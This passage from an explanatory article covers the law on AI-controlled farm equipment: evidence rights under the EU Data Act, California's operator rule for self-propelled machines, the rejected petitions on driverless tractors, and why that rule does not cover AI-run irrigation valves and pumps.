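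The grower's most urgent problem is therefore getting evidence. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected equipment a right to data the equipment generates. This should help growers obtain valve positions and sensor readings, but not necessarily the AI's predictions or reasoning. A grower's log of commands, a water sample from a dripper and photographs of the dosing unit could decide the case. If the grower can find and afford crop insurance that expressly covers software faults, they would not need to prove who was to blame.

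California's Civil Code also prevents a company from using a contract to exempt itself from responsibility for fraud or deliberate harm, but this is little help with an ordinary software mistake.

### California's operator rule

California has a much more direct rule on human control, but it applies to moving vehicles. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may work from elsewhere on the vehicle if suitable controls are within reach.

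A narrow exception covers equipment guided by a furrow. Its operator may walk alongside, but must stay within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls and have a good view of the route and any workers nearby. The equipment may travel no faster than 2 mph (3.2 km/h). An operator watching a tractor by video from an office would not qualify.

The rule dates from the 1970s. It was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. That purpose does not fit driverless tractors well, because they have no driver to protect, but they can still hit someone working in the field.

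### The dispute over driverless tractors

Equipment makers have tried twice to change the rule. In 2019, the state rejected a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers to let people operate autonomous equipment from elsewhere if they followed the manufacturer's instructions. An evaluation by Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, quotes the proposed wording and notes that federal rules have no similar operator requirement.

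The tractor maker Monarch filed the second petition in December 2021. According to a staff evaluation by the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which sets the rules, the petition asked for an exception with stricter conditions, based on those of an experimental permit that Cal/OSHA had given the company. The petition failed by three votes to four in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's petition for updated autonomous tractor regulations denied*, but the trial under the experimental permit continued.

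Supporters argued that driverless equipment would make workers safer, ease labour shortages and allow work around the clock, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* adds that fewer people in the field would mean fewer cases of heat illness. That is plausible, but it is inferred from how many people would be exposed to danger rather than from measured injuries.

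Board members accepted that the technology could improve safety. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that several objected because the year-long trial had not involved farmworker unions or labour groups. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, since the people most likely to be on foot near a driverless tractor had no part in testing it, but it doesn't show that the tractors were dangerous.

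Neither side appears to have published injury rates per hour for driverless and ordinary tractors on similar farms. Farms in other states already use autonomous equipment and could help supply these figures, though serious accidents may be too rare for a small trial to show a difference.

Cal/OSHA has since issued a memo allowing driverless machines only when no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse. The Mendocino Voice reported in mid-2026 on a broader interpretation, that the agency has no authority over a field with no employees because it is not a workplace. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this interpretation. The agency has also proposed conditions for driverless equipment, but Cal-OSHA Reporter notes that machines used in other states far exceed them. At the time of the Mendocino Voice report, there was still no new rule and the operator requirement remained in place.

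### Why the rule does not reach valves and pumps

Pumps and valves don't travel across a field or have "vehicular controls", so an AI in California can open a valve with nobody on the farm, while a furrow-guided machine moving at walking pace needs an operator within 10 feet. The federal label still requires a responsible person for pumps that inject pesticide.

This difference makes sense if the only concern is collisions, because a tractor can hit a worker within seconds and an irrigation valve usually can't hurt anyone that quickly. But the rule doesn't address damage to crops or water supplies. A person standing beside the valve would often be little help against such damage anyway.

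The rule applies less obviously to large sprinkler systems that roll across a field. They move under their own power, but they are not vehicles in the usual sense and normally run without anyone on board. The rule's reference to vehicular controls suggests that it was not written for them.

Other parts of the same regulation are more useful for irrigation. Before servicing agricultural equipment, workers must disconnect the power and wait for movement to stop, unless the equipment must be running for the job. They must also lock out electrical power before maintenance. If these duties cover irrigation pumps, as the wording suggests, a worker must lock off a pump's power before repairing it, so the AI cannot start the pump during the repair.
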